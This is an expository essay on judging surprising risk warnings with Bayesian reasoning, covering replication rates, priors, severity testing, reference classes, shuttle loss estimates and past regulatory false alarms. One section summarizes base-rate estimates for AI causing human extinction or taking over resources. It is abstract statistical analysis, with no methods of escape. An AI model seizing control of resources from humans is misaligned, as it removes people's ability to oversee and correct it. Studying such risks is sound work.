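Bem's critics could soon draw on evidence about the whole field. In the best-known project, the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 psychology findings from 2008. They came from three leading journals, which *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) lists as *Psychological Science*, the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, and the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: Learning, Memory, and Cognition*. The replicators used the original materials and aimed for samples large enough to detect the effects. *Reproducibility* (2025) reports that only 36% of the replications, published in 2015, were statistically significant in the original direction, and that the effects were about half the original size.

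The project also collected ratings of how surprising each original result was, and more surprising results replicated less often (a correlation of about -0.24). Low priors alone would produce this pattern, so it doesn't prove that surprising claims need an extra penalty. Suppose every study detects a real effect 80% of the time and reports a nonexistent one 5% of the time, for a likelihood ratio of 16. Then about 87% of positive results will be true for ordinary hypotheses with a prior of 30%, but only 46% for surprising hypotheses with a prior of 5%. An extra penalty would make sense only if surprising findings failed more often than their low priors already implied, and we can't tell that from the correlation.

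In *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research* (2015), Anna Dreber and colleagues had researchers bet on which of the project's findings would replicate. They then used the market prices to estimate each hypothesis's prior, meaning its probability before the original study. The median was 9%. However, this calculation assumes that the original studies' stated error rates were accurate. If a published finding has even odds of being true and the likelihood ratio was 16, its prior was about 6%. But if selective publication and flexible analysis had raised the false positive rate from 5% to 20%, the ratio would be 4 and the prior 20%. We therefore can't tell from market prices alone whether the hypotheses were improbable or the evidence was poor.

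*Redefine statistical significance* (2018), by Daniel Benjamin and colleagues, puts the prior odds for a psychology hypothesis at roughly 1 to 10. Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. The paper shows that a result that only just meets this threshold has a likelihood ratio of about 3, not the 20 that the 5% might suggest. Such a result would raise the probability of a hypothesis with prior odds of 1 to 10 to only 23%. The paper recommends a threshold of 0.5% for claims of new discoveries.

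The newest large project, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner and colleagues, 2026), covers far more than psychology. It tested 274 positive claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. Reviewers checked the protocols in advance, and the median replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. In total, 151 claims (55.1%) replicated, with a 95% confidence interval of 49.2% to 60.9%. Because some papers contributed several claims, the abstract also gives a rate that counts each paper equally, which is 49.3%. *Only about half of social science findings held up when retested* (Dolan, 2026) reports similar success rates in economics, education, business, sociology and political science.

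*The Quantification of Replicability* (2026) stresses that these percentages depend on what counts as a successful replication. In *Evaluation of replication success*, López-Nicolás (2026) studied the thirteen criteria that the 274-claim project used. At typical sample sizes, none was a reliable test of whether a replication had succeeded. Pooling each original study with its replication, using methods that correct for bias in the original, indicated a real effect in 59.2% to 81.3% of cases, depending on the method. The pooled effects were much closer in size to the replication effects than to the original ones. A failed replication is therefore weaker evidence against a claim than the headline rate suggests, although the original effect was probably exaggerated.

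Adding more published studies doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026) compares meta-analyses, which pool published results, with large replications that several laboratories planned together and reported regardless of the outcome. Their results differ in a consistent direction, which random error wouldn't produce. If the same bias affected which studies were published, averaging fifty of them gives a precise estimate that is still biased.

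### From psychology to risk claims

These results help show how selection weakens published evidence, but an analyst can't use the numbers directly as priors. A replication rate of 55% describes claims that already have a positive study behind them, so it is closer to a posterior than to a prior. If she took 55% as her prior and then multiplied by the study's likelihood ratio, she would count the study twice, this time in the claim's favour. The rate is also too high a prior for the claim in the chemist's memo, which is backed by an argument rather than an experiment.

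Laboratory biology is probably the closest of these fields to toxicology. *The Quantification of Replicability* cites a 2021 project on cancer biology in which 40% of 97 positive results replicated, and the median effect was 85% smaller than the original. Sports science also measures the body, and *Estimating the Replicability of Sports and Exercise Science Research* reports that 7 of 25 replications (28%) succeeded.

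For risk claims, the shrinking effects may matter more than the failed replications. A replication usually counts as a success if it finds an effect in the same direction as the original. Such a result would support the chemist's mechanism but not the forecast of ten thousand cases. A substance that does 85% less damage than first reported is still harmful, but it may make hardly anyone ill.

Selection may also work differently for hazards. Psychology journals favour positive results, and newspapers and campaigners may favour alarming ones. But a manufacturer that finds kidney damage in its own tests has a reason to keep quiet. If companies often withhold such findings, some true hazards never reach the public, and a lack of published warnings is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The track record of past warnings about technology shows how these pressures balance more directly than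 any replication rate from psychology.

### Surprise as a sign that the model is wrong

A surprising report can also be a reason to doubt the assumptions behind the prior. In that case it often makes the claim more probable.

Suppose the analyst's prior of 1 in 1,000 comes from a list of additives, one in a thousand of which caused a recorded outbreak. She is 90% confident in the list, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is badly incomplete, because doctors rarely connect kidney disease with insulation, and that the true rate is 1 in 20. Her overall prior is then about 0.6%. The memo, with its likelihood ratio of 50, raises the probability that the retardant is harmful to about 23%, compared with 4.8% if she had trusted the list completely.

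The memo also raises the probability that the list is incomplete from 10% to about 27%, because persuasive memos are more common when many additives are harmful. Her prior for the next additive should therefore be about 1.4%, more than double the 0.6% she began with. An analyst who lowers her estimate whenever a warning surprises her would miss this update and keep being surprised by true warnings.

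But the same surprise could come from a mistaken view of chemists. If she thought that only 1% of harmless substances attract good memos, and the agency then received forty such memos in a month, she should suspect that good memos are easy to write. To find out which assumption was wrong, she could check whether the substances in the last few memos turned out to be harmful.

Bayes' rule can only redistribute probability among hypotheses that already have some, so it is less useful when nobody has thought of the right explanation. Baras notes that a person may reasonably lose confidence in the usual assumptions before thinking of a replacement, because they expect somebody will find one. The analyst can allow for this by reserving a few per cent of her prior for possibilities she hasn't listed, and she should set this reserve before she reads the memo.

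### Whether the feeling itself is evidence

Another defence of the extra discount is that experts know more than they can put into words. A toxicologist who has read hundreds of reports may feel sure that a proposed reaction is wrong before she can say why. If her explicit prior came from a simple table, her disbelief may reflect information that the table lacks.

She can treat her disbelief as evidence and estimate its strength from her record. Suppose her notes show that she felt this kind of disbelief toward 30% of the claims that proved true and 60% of those that proved false. Her disbelief then has a likelihood ratio of one half, which would lower a prior of 10% to about 5%, a useful but modest correction. If she set the prior by instinct, it already reflects her disbelief and she should not adjust it again. If she has no experience with flame retardants, her disbelief is probably not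 evidence either way.

Surprise may also reflect how much a claim matters, not just how improbable it seems. Baras and Na'aman argue in *What Makes Something Surprising?* that a fact surprises someone when it is both unexpected and significant to that person. The exact number of dust specks on a desk is unexpected, but it surprises nobody because it doesn't matter to them. If that is right, a warning of ten thousand illnesses will surprise people partly because illness matters so much. Discounting the warning for being surprising would then mean giving it a lower probability partly because the harm is serious. To check for this, the toxicologist could imagine that the same reaction merely gave damp walls a faint smell. If she no longer finds the chemistry hard to believe, her doubt came from the seriousness of the harm.

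### Judging claims by how severely they were tested

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics at Virginia Tech, would avoid this dispute by not using priors. Mayo (2014), in *Some surprising facts about (the problem of) surprising facts*, sets two conditions for good evidence. The data must fit the claim, and a fit that good must be improbable if the claim is false. She calls this the severity requirement. It requires the fit to be surprising if the claim is false, but it doesn't matter whether anyone finds the claim itself surprising.

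Mayo's paper is partly about a different kind of double counting, which is using the same data both to form a hypothesis and to support it. Her example is a dent in her 1976 Camaro. She searched near the scene for a car whose tail fin matched the dent, found one, and persuaded the police to have its driver, Smith, back it into her car. The fin fitted perfectly and had silver paint chips on it. She had used the dent both to choose Smith and as evidence against him, but she considers the evidence good because the wrong car would almost certainly not have fitted so well.

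Severity and low priors conflict in an example from *Comedy hour at the Bayesian (epistemology) retreat*, a post on Mayo's blog. A student, Isaac, gets very high scores on a set of tests. Students who are ready for college almost always score this well, and those who aren't do so only 5% of the time. But Isaac comes from Fewready Town, where one student in a thousand is ready, so a likelihood ratio of 20 raises the probability that he is ready from 0.1% to only about 2%. Mayo still thinks the scores are good evidence that he is ready. She considers it a fallacy to treat the share of ready students in the town as the probability that Isaac in particular is ready. She adds that if the Bayesian would call him unready whatever he scored, the test could not have shown that he was ready.

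One reader replied that if 10 of 1,000 balls are red, and someone picks one at random and hides it, the chance that it is red still seems to be 1 in 100, although its colour is already fixed. The reply is convincing for anyone who has to make a decision, because nearly all the high scorers in Fewready Town will be unready, just as nearly all positive tests for a very rare disease are false. Mayo's complaint about the test is fair, but a Bayesian can answer it by giving Isaac more tests. If the tests are independent, a second high score raises the probability that he is ready to 29%, and a third raises it to 89%.

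Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, agree with Mayo that claims should face tests they could fail, but think her account leaves out how specific a claim is. They compare a forecast of three rainy days in Turin next month with a forecast of rain on the third, fourth and seventh. The second is much more impressive if it comes true, because it rules out many more outcomes. They also argue that a test is severe only relative to an alternative. One white swan refutes the claim that all swans are black, but does little to show whether 90% of swans are white or fewer than 80% are. They would measure a test's value by its expected effect on the odds between competing hypotheses.

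One of Mayo's own examples shows that her method still has a practical strength. A leaking cooling system discharges water that should average about 150°F, and 153°F would be an emergency for the ecosystem. The average of 100 measurements is 152°F, with a standard error of 1 degree. If the true average were 150°F or lower, a result this high would occur less than 3% of the time, so there is good evidence that the water is too hot. But if the true average were 153°F, the measured average would be above 152°F about 84% of the time. The claim of an emergency has therefore passed a very weak test, even though the same data strongly support the claim that the water is above 150°F.

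The building-safety agency can't use severity to decide whether to pay for tests in houses, because it has to decide before any test has been run. By Mayo's standard, a claim that nobody has tried to refute has no good evidence behind it. That may be true, but a 5% chance of kidney disease in thousands of homes calls for a different decision than a one in a billion chance. Once the agency has decided to pay, severity is a good guide to which test to buy. The agency should choose one that the claim would be very likely to fail if the retardant were harmless.

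### Low priors and weak evidence

People often reject a warning by saying the evidence isn't convincing. This can mean the evidence is weak, or that it is fairly strong but the prior was very low. Both can lead to the same probability. One analyst gives the chemist's warning a prior of 1 in 200 and the memo a likelihood ratio of 2. Another gives a prior of 1 in 5,000 and a ratio of 50. Both end up at about 1%, and both might say they aren't convinced.

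The two analysts disagree about nearly everything else. If the chemist found an error and withdrew the memo, the first analyst would drop to 0.02% and the second to 0.5%. A careful defence of the chemistry could persuade the second analyst to give the memo a ratio of 50, which would raise her estimate to 20%. It wouldn't move the first analyst, who already thinks well of the memo and would need a reason to think that dangerous additives are more common than she had assumed. The chemist can't know which argument to make until the analysts say whether they doubt the prior or the evidence.

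A lack of proof is a reason to lower the probability only if proof should have turned up by now. Nobody has measured the breakdown product in a house, but if nobody has tried, the missing measurement is about equally likely whether or not the retardant is dangerous, so the analyst should leave her estimate unchanged. Suppose instead that inspectors had tested the dust in fifty damp homes, using a method that would find the product 90% of the time if the chemist were right. Finding nothing would then have a likelihood ratio of about one tenth and would lower both analysts' estimates from 1% to about 0.1%.

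## Base rates from comparable events

The analyst's prior of 1 in 1,000 came from a quick count of building additives that had made residents ill. Forecasters call this approach the outside view because it sets aside most details of a case and relies on how often similar cases turned out badly. Freitas-Groff gives the usual reasons for starting this way in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, a 2023 exercise. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo wrote in 1993 that the outside view is much more likely to be realistic than an estimate built from the details, if people apply both with equal skill. Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that the best forecasters typically start from a base rate and then adjust it.

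### Counting cases step by step

A more careful count for the flame retardant would go like this:

1. Define the harm clearly enough that two people would count the same cases. The analyst chooses an outbreak in which a building additive makes more than ten thousand residents ill.
2. List the candidate reference classes before looking up any counts, so that the answers can't influence the choice. She writes down all common additives since 1950, and flame retardants from the same chemical family.
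3. Count the events and the exposures. Suppose she finds 500 additives, each in use for forty years, and two outbreaks.
4. Convert to the period of interest. Two outbreaks among 500 additives is 1 in 250, but that covers forty years of use and the chemist's deadline is ten. The additives add up to 2,000 decades of use, so the rate is 1 in 1,000 per decade.
5. Repeat the count for the other classes and weight the results.
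6. Adjust for whatever is new about this case.

The conversion in step 4 is accurate only for small rates. A harm with a 2% chance each year has a 40% chance over 25 years (1 − 0.98²⁵), not the 50% you get by multiplying 2% by 25. The conversion also assumes that the risk is the same every year. If both outbreaks came in an additive's fourth decade, because the illness is slow to develop, then the rate was zero for three decades and 1 in 250 in the fourth. A retardant that has been in houses for forty years would need the fourth-decade rate.

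The counts can be wrong in either direction. Doctors may have missed outbreaks, which would make the rate too low. Drawing the list of additives from current catalogues would also make it too low, since manufacturers have withdrawn some of the harmful ones. Leaving out old additives that people forgot because they did no harm would make the rate too high, because those additives belong in the denominator.

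For the last step, the analyst can give a new feature a likelihood ratio. Suppose the retardant sheds dust, as one in five harmless additives does, and she thinks four in five harmful ones do. The ratio is 4, which raises her prior from 0.1% to about 0.4%. She should be wary of features she noticed only by studying the two outbreaks, because any two cases share many features by chance.

### When two classes disagree

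The chemical family has only five members, with a combined twenty decades of use, and one of them caused one of the two outbreaks. That is a rate of 1 in 20 per decade, fifty times the rate for all additives. With the memo's likelihood ratio of 50, the analyst would end at 4.8% if she started from the rate for all additives and at 72% if she started from the family's rate.

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach wrote in 1949 that finding the probability of a single event requires putting it in a class, and that every event belongs to many classes with different frequencies. In 2007 Alan Hájek distinguished two versions of the problem. One is a problem for theories that give every event a single true probability, because nothing seems to settle which class supplies it. The other is the practical question of which class to use. Hájek argued that probabilities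 are always conditional on some description, so there is no plain probability that John Smith will live to 61, only the probability given, for instance, that he is a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis.

*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) argues that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". Höltgen treats every probability as the output of a prediction method, which simplifies a situation and turns the simplified version into a number. When doctors told Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, they were presumably describing her as a woman with a certain gene mutation and looking up the rate for such women. Another doctor might choose a different description and get a different number, and neither would be her one true risk. The important property of a method is calibration, meaning that its predictions add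 up to the number of events that happen, so people can choose a method they expect to be calibrated on the cases they care about.

The retardant example shows how two conflicting methods can both pass this test. Using the broad class, the analyst expects 500 × 0.001 = 0.5 outbreaks among all additives over the next decade. If she splits the list, she expects 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 outbreaks from the chemical family and 0.25 from the other 495 additives, for the same total of 0.5. The methods differ only in where they place the outbreaks. An agency that inspects only this family of retardants should therefore prefer the second method, as long as the family's rate is reliable.

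One outbreak in twenty decades is compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to nearly 30% per decade. Two outbreaks in 2,000 decades give a tighter range, from about 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 280 per decade. Narrow classes usually resemble the new case more closely but contain fewer events, so the analyst has to balance resemblance against sample size. Höltgen grants that for a few very grave decisions, hoping for calibration is too big an assumption. He is right that there is no true class to discover, but this doesn't help much when the analyst has only a single warning and one past outbreak.

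She can still combine the classes, but the result depends on the method. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that the chemical family matters, the ordinary average is correct and gives about 2.6%. If she regards the two rates as rough measurements of the same quantity, she might take the geometric mean of the odds, which gives about 0.7%. The geometric mean is lower because very low rates affect it more than they affect the ordinary average. Either way, once she has used the family to set her prior, she can't also count membership in it as evidence from the memo.

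### The space shuttle

Few disputed estimates of the chance of a disaster can be checked against a record long enough to settle them, but those for the space shuttle can. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of *Challenger*, which broke up in January 1986 on the programme's 25th mission. In his appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the higher figures coming from working engineers and the lower ones from management.

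A range safety officer studied earlier solid-fuel rockets, which resembled the shuttle's two boosters. Out of nearly 2,900 flights, 121 failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman adjusted this to about 1 in 50 for mature designs, because many of the failures came from early flights whose mistakes engineers later corrected. He thought that special care with parts and inspection might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials rejected the comparison. They said that those rockets had carried no people, and that a crewed vehicle's chance of success was necessarily close to 1.

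The shuttle flew 135 missions before it retired in 2011. NASA lost two, *Challenger* and then *Columbia* in 2003, a loss rate of about 1 in 68 missions.

| Estimate of the chance of loss per flight | Expected losses in 135 flights | Chance of exactly two losses |
|---|---|---|
| Management, 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 | about one in a million |
| Engineers, 1 in 100 | 1.4 | 24% |
| Mature solid rockets, 1 in 50 | 2.7 | 25% |
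| All earlier solid rockets, 1 in 25 | 5.4 | 6% |

The two losses favour the engineers' figure over management's by a likelihood ratio of about 260,000. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the managers, because Feynman published the estimates after *Challenger* and the engineers may have spoken with hindsight. The 110 later flights are a fairer test. The engineers' rate implies 1.1 losses among them, and management's implies about 0.001. One shuttle was lost, which still favours the engineers' figure by more than 300 to 1.

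The 24 safe flights before *Challenger* were almost no help in choosing between the two estimates. If the risk of a loss was 1 in 100 per flight, there was still a 79% chance of completing all 24 safely, so the safe record favoured management's estimate by a ratio of only about 1.3. The earlier rockets were useful because there were thousands of them.

The rocket class was less accurate on the details. Hot gas leaking through a booster joint destroyed *Challenger*, but *Columbia* broke up on re-entry because a piece of foam had damaged its wing during launch. Only one of the 270 boosters flown failed, whereas a rate of 1 in 50 predicts more than five failures. The class therefore overestimated the danger from boosters and left out the heat shield, and its total was close partly because these errors offset each other. Even so, the crudest estimate from the class, 1 in 25, was too high by a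 factor of less than three, while the estimate from management, which refused to use the class, was too low by a factor of more than a thousand.

### Catastrophes since antiquity

Some warnings concern harms far larger than any caused by building materials or rockets. In *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, Jacob Steinhardt, who studies AI at the University of California, Berkeley, looks for a base rate in the worst recorded events. He combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, forced labour, famines, epidemics and natural disasters, then divided each death toll by the world's population when the event began. By this measure, 85 events killed at least 0.1% of humanity. Eight famines, five epidemics and four wars each killed at least 1% in less than a decade.

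Eleven of the seventeen events have happened since 1500, a rate of about 2% per year. For events that kill at least 10% of humanity, Steinhardt estimates a rate of 0.2% per year, or about 5% over the next 25 years. He gets the annual rate from a curve on which an event ten times as deadly is ten times as rare.

His estimate depends heavily on the curve. Only two events on the list killed more than 10%, the Black Death (27%) and the Plague of Justinian (15%), and both came before 1500. Two in about 2,000 years is a rate of 0.1% per year, half of what he reports. Under the curve, about half of the events above 1% should also exceed 2%, but only two of the eleven since 1500 did, the Second World War and the Spanish flu. If frequency instead fell with the square of the death toll, the rate for a 10% catastrophe would be 0.02% per year, and the chance over 25 years would be about 0.5%. A reader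 who wants a base rate for such an event should use the whole range from 0.5% to 5% over 25 years.

The choice of period also matters, since none of the seventeen began after 1945. Steinhardt counts nine famines that killed at least 0.1% of humanity in the first half of the twentieth century and one in the second half. For major wars, the counts are five and one. He thinks better food production explains much of the fall in famines and will probably last, whereas the fall in wars may depend on American dominance, which could end. An analyst who starts the count in 1950 assumes that both causes will continue, while one who starts in 1500 assumes that at least one won't. The older records are also less complete, since famines appear to become more common in recent centuries, when better technology should have made them rarer.

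### Whether new technology is the right class

Steinhardt argues from the same history that being a new technology can't by itself raise something's risk far above the base rate, since people have developed a great many technologies and none has caused a catastrophe on this scale. He thinks a resemblance to the things that did cause catastrophes can raise it. He sorts these into large natural events, self-replicating organisms that their victims have not adapted to, and coordinated groups of people seeking land, resources or power. A cause of global harm must either start at a global scale or have some way to reach it, such as replication or coordination.

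By this test, engineered pathogens are worrying because they replicate, and nuclear weapons because they make the worst wars deadlier. He also includes AI, since software can copy itself and people could train AI systems to coordinate. The flame retardant has none of these features. It could still make ten thousand people ill because builders have already put it in many houses, but it can't spread beyond those houses.

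The first half of Steinhardt's argument depends on how he classifies causes. He counts the world wars under war and the Mexican smallpox epidemic of 1520 under epidemics, although industrial weapons contributed to the wars and ocean-going ships carried the smallpox. He stresses that many catastrophes had several causes, so a fairer summary would be that no technology has caused a catastrophe unless a war, a disease or a famine also contributed. His sources also leave out slow harms from everyday products such as tobacco, which appears on none of the five lists.

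A list of past catastrophes shows how common a feature is among disasters, but a likelihood ratio also depends on how common it is among cases where nothing happened. Five of the seventeen catastrophes were epidemics, so about 30% involved something that copies itself. If only 1% of harmless technologies copy themselves, and dangerous technologies resemble past catastrophes in this respect, then self-replication multiplies the odds of disaster by about 30. But if the comparison is with microbes, nearly all of which copy themselves without harming anyone, self-replication is hardly evidence of danger.

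Steinhardt starts on this with a second reference class, the extinction of other species. Between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, a third of mammal species heavier than ten kilograms disappeared, compared with about 4% at the normal rate. Losses were 5% in Africa, where animals had evolved alongside humans, and 67% in Australasia, where they hadn't. The review he follows attributes the losses mostly to humans and partly to climate change. Yet most predators never exterminate their prey, because the prey evolve defences and a predator that eats too many of them starves. Humans were an exception because they could live in many places and eat many things, which is a narrower and more useful feature than being a new predator.

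### Reference classes for AI

Freitas-Groff took this approach further in 2023. He wanted a prior for human extinction by 2070 caused by superhuman artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in all areas. No such system existed, so he collected classes that its arrival might loosely belong to. The table gives his averages for a fifty-year period.

| Reference class | What he counted | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
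|---|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | Share of other species that died out | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| Threatening inventions | Human extinctions, of which there were none | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 2.3% | 0.06% |
| AI systems up to then | Serious incidents, extrapolated to eight billion deaths | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids and bioweapons | Estimated chance that they kill everyone | 0.005% | 0.0004% |

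One author's prior for extinction ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined the reference classes, with averages between 0.03% and 4%. He gave the most weight to the species class, followed by the known extinction threats.

Much of the spread comes from the denominator, which is the number of species counted as newly intelligent. Half of all species of megafauna, the largest animals, died out soon after humans arrived, so the rate is 50% if humans are the only example. Freitas-Groff also considers counting all eight living species of great ape. As far as he knows, the other seven caused no extinctions, so the rate falls to 50% ÷ 8, or about 6%. Counting all 450 or so primate species reduces it to 0.1%.

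The classes also measure different things. A car recall involves a serious defect, but one far less severe than extinction, so the 2.3% for consumer products is weak evidence about the risk of everyone dying. No invention has ended humanity, so the figure for inventions depends mostly on a formula for events that have never happened. The asteroid estimates come from astronomy and have a much firmer basis, but asteroids have no goals. Freitas-Groff suspects that this makes the estimates too low for AI, since killing everyone by accident is hard.

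Another disagreement is about how fast AI would act. Humans took thousands of years to exterminate the megafauna. If AI acts on the world no faster than a biological species does, almost none of the comparable harm from AI would occur within fifty years. If its speed depends on how much computing it does, he estimates that all of it could. He weights the two assumptions equally, which is a reasonable way to admit ignorance, but no base rate supports those weights.

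His second measure is takeover, which he defines as the share of the resources otherwise available to humans that AI would control. This prior runs from 5% to 60%, with averages of about 16% and 26%. These percentages are shares of resources, not probabilities of disaster, and they come from facts such as the half of the world's land that humans use and the share of assets that governments and companies hold. Governments control a large part of most economies without wiping out their citizens, and Freitas-Groff notes that AI control of resources could even be good for people. His takeover figures are much higher than his extinction figures mainly because control of resources need not harm people. He expects the risk of a permanent loss of human control to lie between the two.

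He calls the exercise rough, and two of his averages fall outside the range of the estimates they summarize, which is impossible unless the weights or the ranges are wrong. The geometric mean for existing AI systems, 0.14%, is higher than the highest estimate he lists for that class, 0.10%. The ordinary average for AI's future share of the economy, 30.5%, is below the lowest estimate, 34.3%. The class of existing AI systems is also out of date, because it uses incidents from before 2023 and a measure of which work tasks machines could do in 2017.

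Despite these problems, the classes still put loose limits on the prior. Someone who gives AI extinction a prior of one in a billion has to explain why all of these classes are misleading. So does someone who starts above 50%, since most of the classes give far less. Between those limits, the classes mainly help people find the source of their disagreement. If one person starts at 5% and another at 0.005%, the first is probably thinking of humans and mammoths and the second of asteroids.

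### Harms nobody has imagined

A more basic objection is that a count of past events leaves out harms that have never occurred and that nobody has thought of. Nassim Taleb uses the term "Lucretius problem" for the tendency to treat the worst event on record as the worst possible. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) consider this problem especially serious for advanced AI, where analysts can't even list the events that need probabilities.

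The objection is weaker for some base rates than for others. The analyst counted outbreaks of illness regardless of cause, so her rate already includes outbreaks whose causes nobody had foreseen. Steinhardt's curve also assigns some probability to events deadlier than the Black Death. Such base rates therefore still apply when an unforeseen mechanism causes a familiar kind of harm, unless a new technology makes that harm much more common. They are unreliable when the harm itself is of a new kind.

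Carpenter and colleagues propose that an agency write detailed stories of disasters and ask insurance underwriters to estimate how likely each disaster is and how much damage it would do. They divide events into those that people have observed, those that people have imagined but not observed, and those that nobody has imagined. Each story moves one event from the third group to the second. The underwriters also keep track of real events. The agency then combines their estimates with recorded losses, publishes the result, and starts again with another story.

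Their model for this is an exercise that the US Treasury runs for terrorism insurance. In one scenario, a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT explodes at a particular street corner in Atlanta on a Tuesday morning, and the wind carries radioactive caesium about ten kilometres to the north-east. Insurers have to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and workers' medical bills, even though nothing like it has ever happened.

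To calculate the expected benefit, suppose an imagined disaster has a 1 in 500 chance of happening each year and would cost $10 billion, for an expected loss of $20 million a year. An analyst who relies on history and would have thought of only 30% of such disasters unaided leaves out $14 million of that on average. The paper's proof that such an analyst underestimates the total uses the same reasoning.

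The proof assumes that the underwriters' errors average zero. Underwriters can eventually use claims to check whether they overestimated the risk of a real disaster, but they can't do this for an imagined one. Vivid stories may also make people overestimate a risk, which is why Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and the underwriters to work separately. An underwriter who didn't invent the story has less reason to believe it. Separating them seems sensible, but the paper supports it with a mathematical model rather than a trial. The Treasury exercise doesn't test it either, because insurers mainly answer questions about losses and don't estimate how likely the bomb is.

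A detailed story, such as a bomb at a particular corner on a particular Tuesday, helps an underwriter estimate damage, but the chance of that exact event is practically zero. An insurer needs the chance of any similar attack in any city, so somebody has to decide how many other attacks the story stands for, which is the reference class problem again. Adding up many stories also brings back the danger of counting one route to disaster several times under different names.

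For ordinary harms, an analyst can check the total of the estimated probabilities against the historical rate. The analyst's 500 additives caused two outbreaks in forty years, or one every twenty years. If her colleagues write thirty stories about poisonous additives, and the underwriters' probabilities add up to an outbreak every two years, the estimates are probably too high, or the stories overlap, or something has recently made additives more dangerous. She should accept the higher figure only if she can say what has changed.

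## How often past warnings about technology proved right

The analyst built her prior by counting additives. She could instead use the share of past warnings like the chemist's that turned out to be true. That share already accounts for somebody having raised the alarm, so, as with the replication rates from psychology, she shouldn't also multiply it by the memo's likelihood ratio.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

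One attempt at a record came out of the dispute over the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against a serious possible harm before anyone has proved it. Critics say this leads governments to regulate harmless things. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, searched the literature and interviewed experts for cases that somebody had described as needless regulation. They found 88, then checked whether later science supported the complaint. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, updated the work for the European Environment Agency in 2013. Their list divides like this:

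| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Radon in houses |
| Unresolved | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm that no regulator acted on | 11 | Measles-mumps-rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at too narrow a risk | 7 | Hair dyes and certain cancers |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

A case counted as a false positive only if a regulator had taken compulsory action and later evidence showed, with at least 67% confidence, that the suspected risk did not exist.

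Saccharin met both. In 1977 the United States required a warning label on the sweetener because it caused bladder cancer in rats, but scientists now generally agree that it doesn't in people. Food irradiation did too. The US Food and Drug Administration withdrew its permission for irradiated canned bacon in 1968, after animals that ate irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring, and approved no new uses until the 1980s. By then the World Health Organization had reviewed the studies and found such food safe. The other two cases, Southern corn leaf blight and swine flu, weren't warnings about a technology. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had extra corn planted because it expected the blight to ruin much of the harvest. The disease returned but did far less damage than the year before, probably because the weather had changed.

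### The swine flu programme of 1976

In late January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a respiratory infection, and one died after a forced march. They had a new strain of influenza that resembled the one that caused the 1918–19 pandemic, which killed 40 to 50 million people. Officials had several reasons to expect an epidemic the following winter. New strains usually caused a few cases late in one flu season and many more the next, and every previous new strain had caused a major epidemic. There were also theories that big epidemics came every eleven years and that dangerous strains returned after sixty or seventy years.

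These reasons were weaker than they looked. The recent epidemics had come in 1946, 1957 and 1968, so the eleven-year theory predicted the next one for 1979. The record of new strains was short, and earlier strains that infected a few people and vanished had probably gone unnoticed. Even if all three known new strains had caused epidemics, the 1/(n + 2) formula that gave Freedonia a 2% chance of a record summer would give a 20% chance that the next strain would not cause one.

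President Gerald Ford's scientific advisers voted unanimously for mass vaccination, and he asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. A member of the government's vaccine committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer. Others thought that waiting would get the vaccine to people too late, because in 1957 doctors had given only about a quarter of the doses when the worst outbreaks began. Two British researchers infected six volunteers with the virus. Only four developed symptoms, all minor, and the researchers concluded that a pandemic was very unlikely.

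About 40 million of the country's 200 million people had the vaccine before the government suspended the programme. By mid-December, health officials had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease, six of them fatal. The disease struck one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. Swine flu did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter.

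Hansen and Tickner think it is far from obvious, even in hindsight, that the decision was wrong. Figures from earlier pandemics support this view. The 1957 pandemic cost the United States $7 billion and the 1968 one $3.9 billion. Leaving side effects aside, if vaccination could prevent half of such a loss, spending $135 million was worthwhile as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 4% for one like 1957's, or 7% for one like 1968's. An official who put that chance at 10% would expect nine programmes out of ten to look like false alarms. One false alarm is therefore weak evidence of whether the official's probability was accurate, unless the official had claimed to be nearly certain.

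### What four in 88 measures

The review's four in 88, or about 5%, isn't the false-alarm rate for warnings, partly because it leaves out false alarms that no regulator acted on. In 1998 a study of twelve children suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism. Several large studies then found no link, and ten of the original twelve authors withdrew their support for the finding, but in the meantime fewer British parents had their children vaccinated. Most people would call this a false alarm, but it isn't among the four because no regulator restricted the vaccine.

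That exclusion could hide almost any number of false warnings. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 warnings, of which 900 are false. It dismisses 880 of the false ones and regulates in response to the other 20, and later research convincingly shows that four of those 20 were false. A search for regulatory false positives would then find only four, although 90% of the warnings were false. The analyst at the building-safety agency needs the 90% figure, because she has only just received the chemist's memo and her agency hasn't yet decided whether to dismiss it or regulate.

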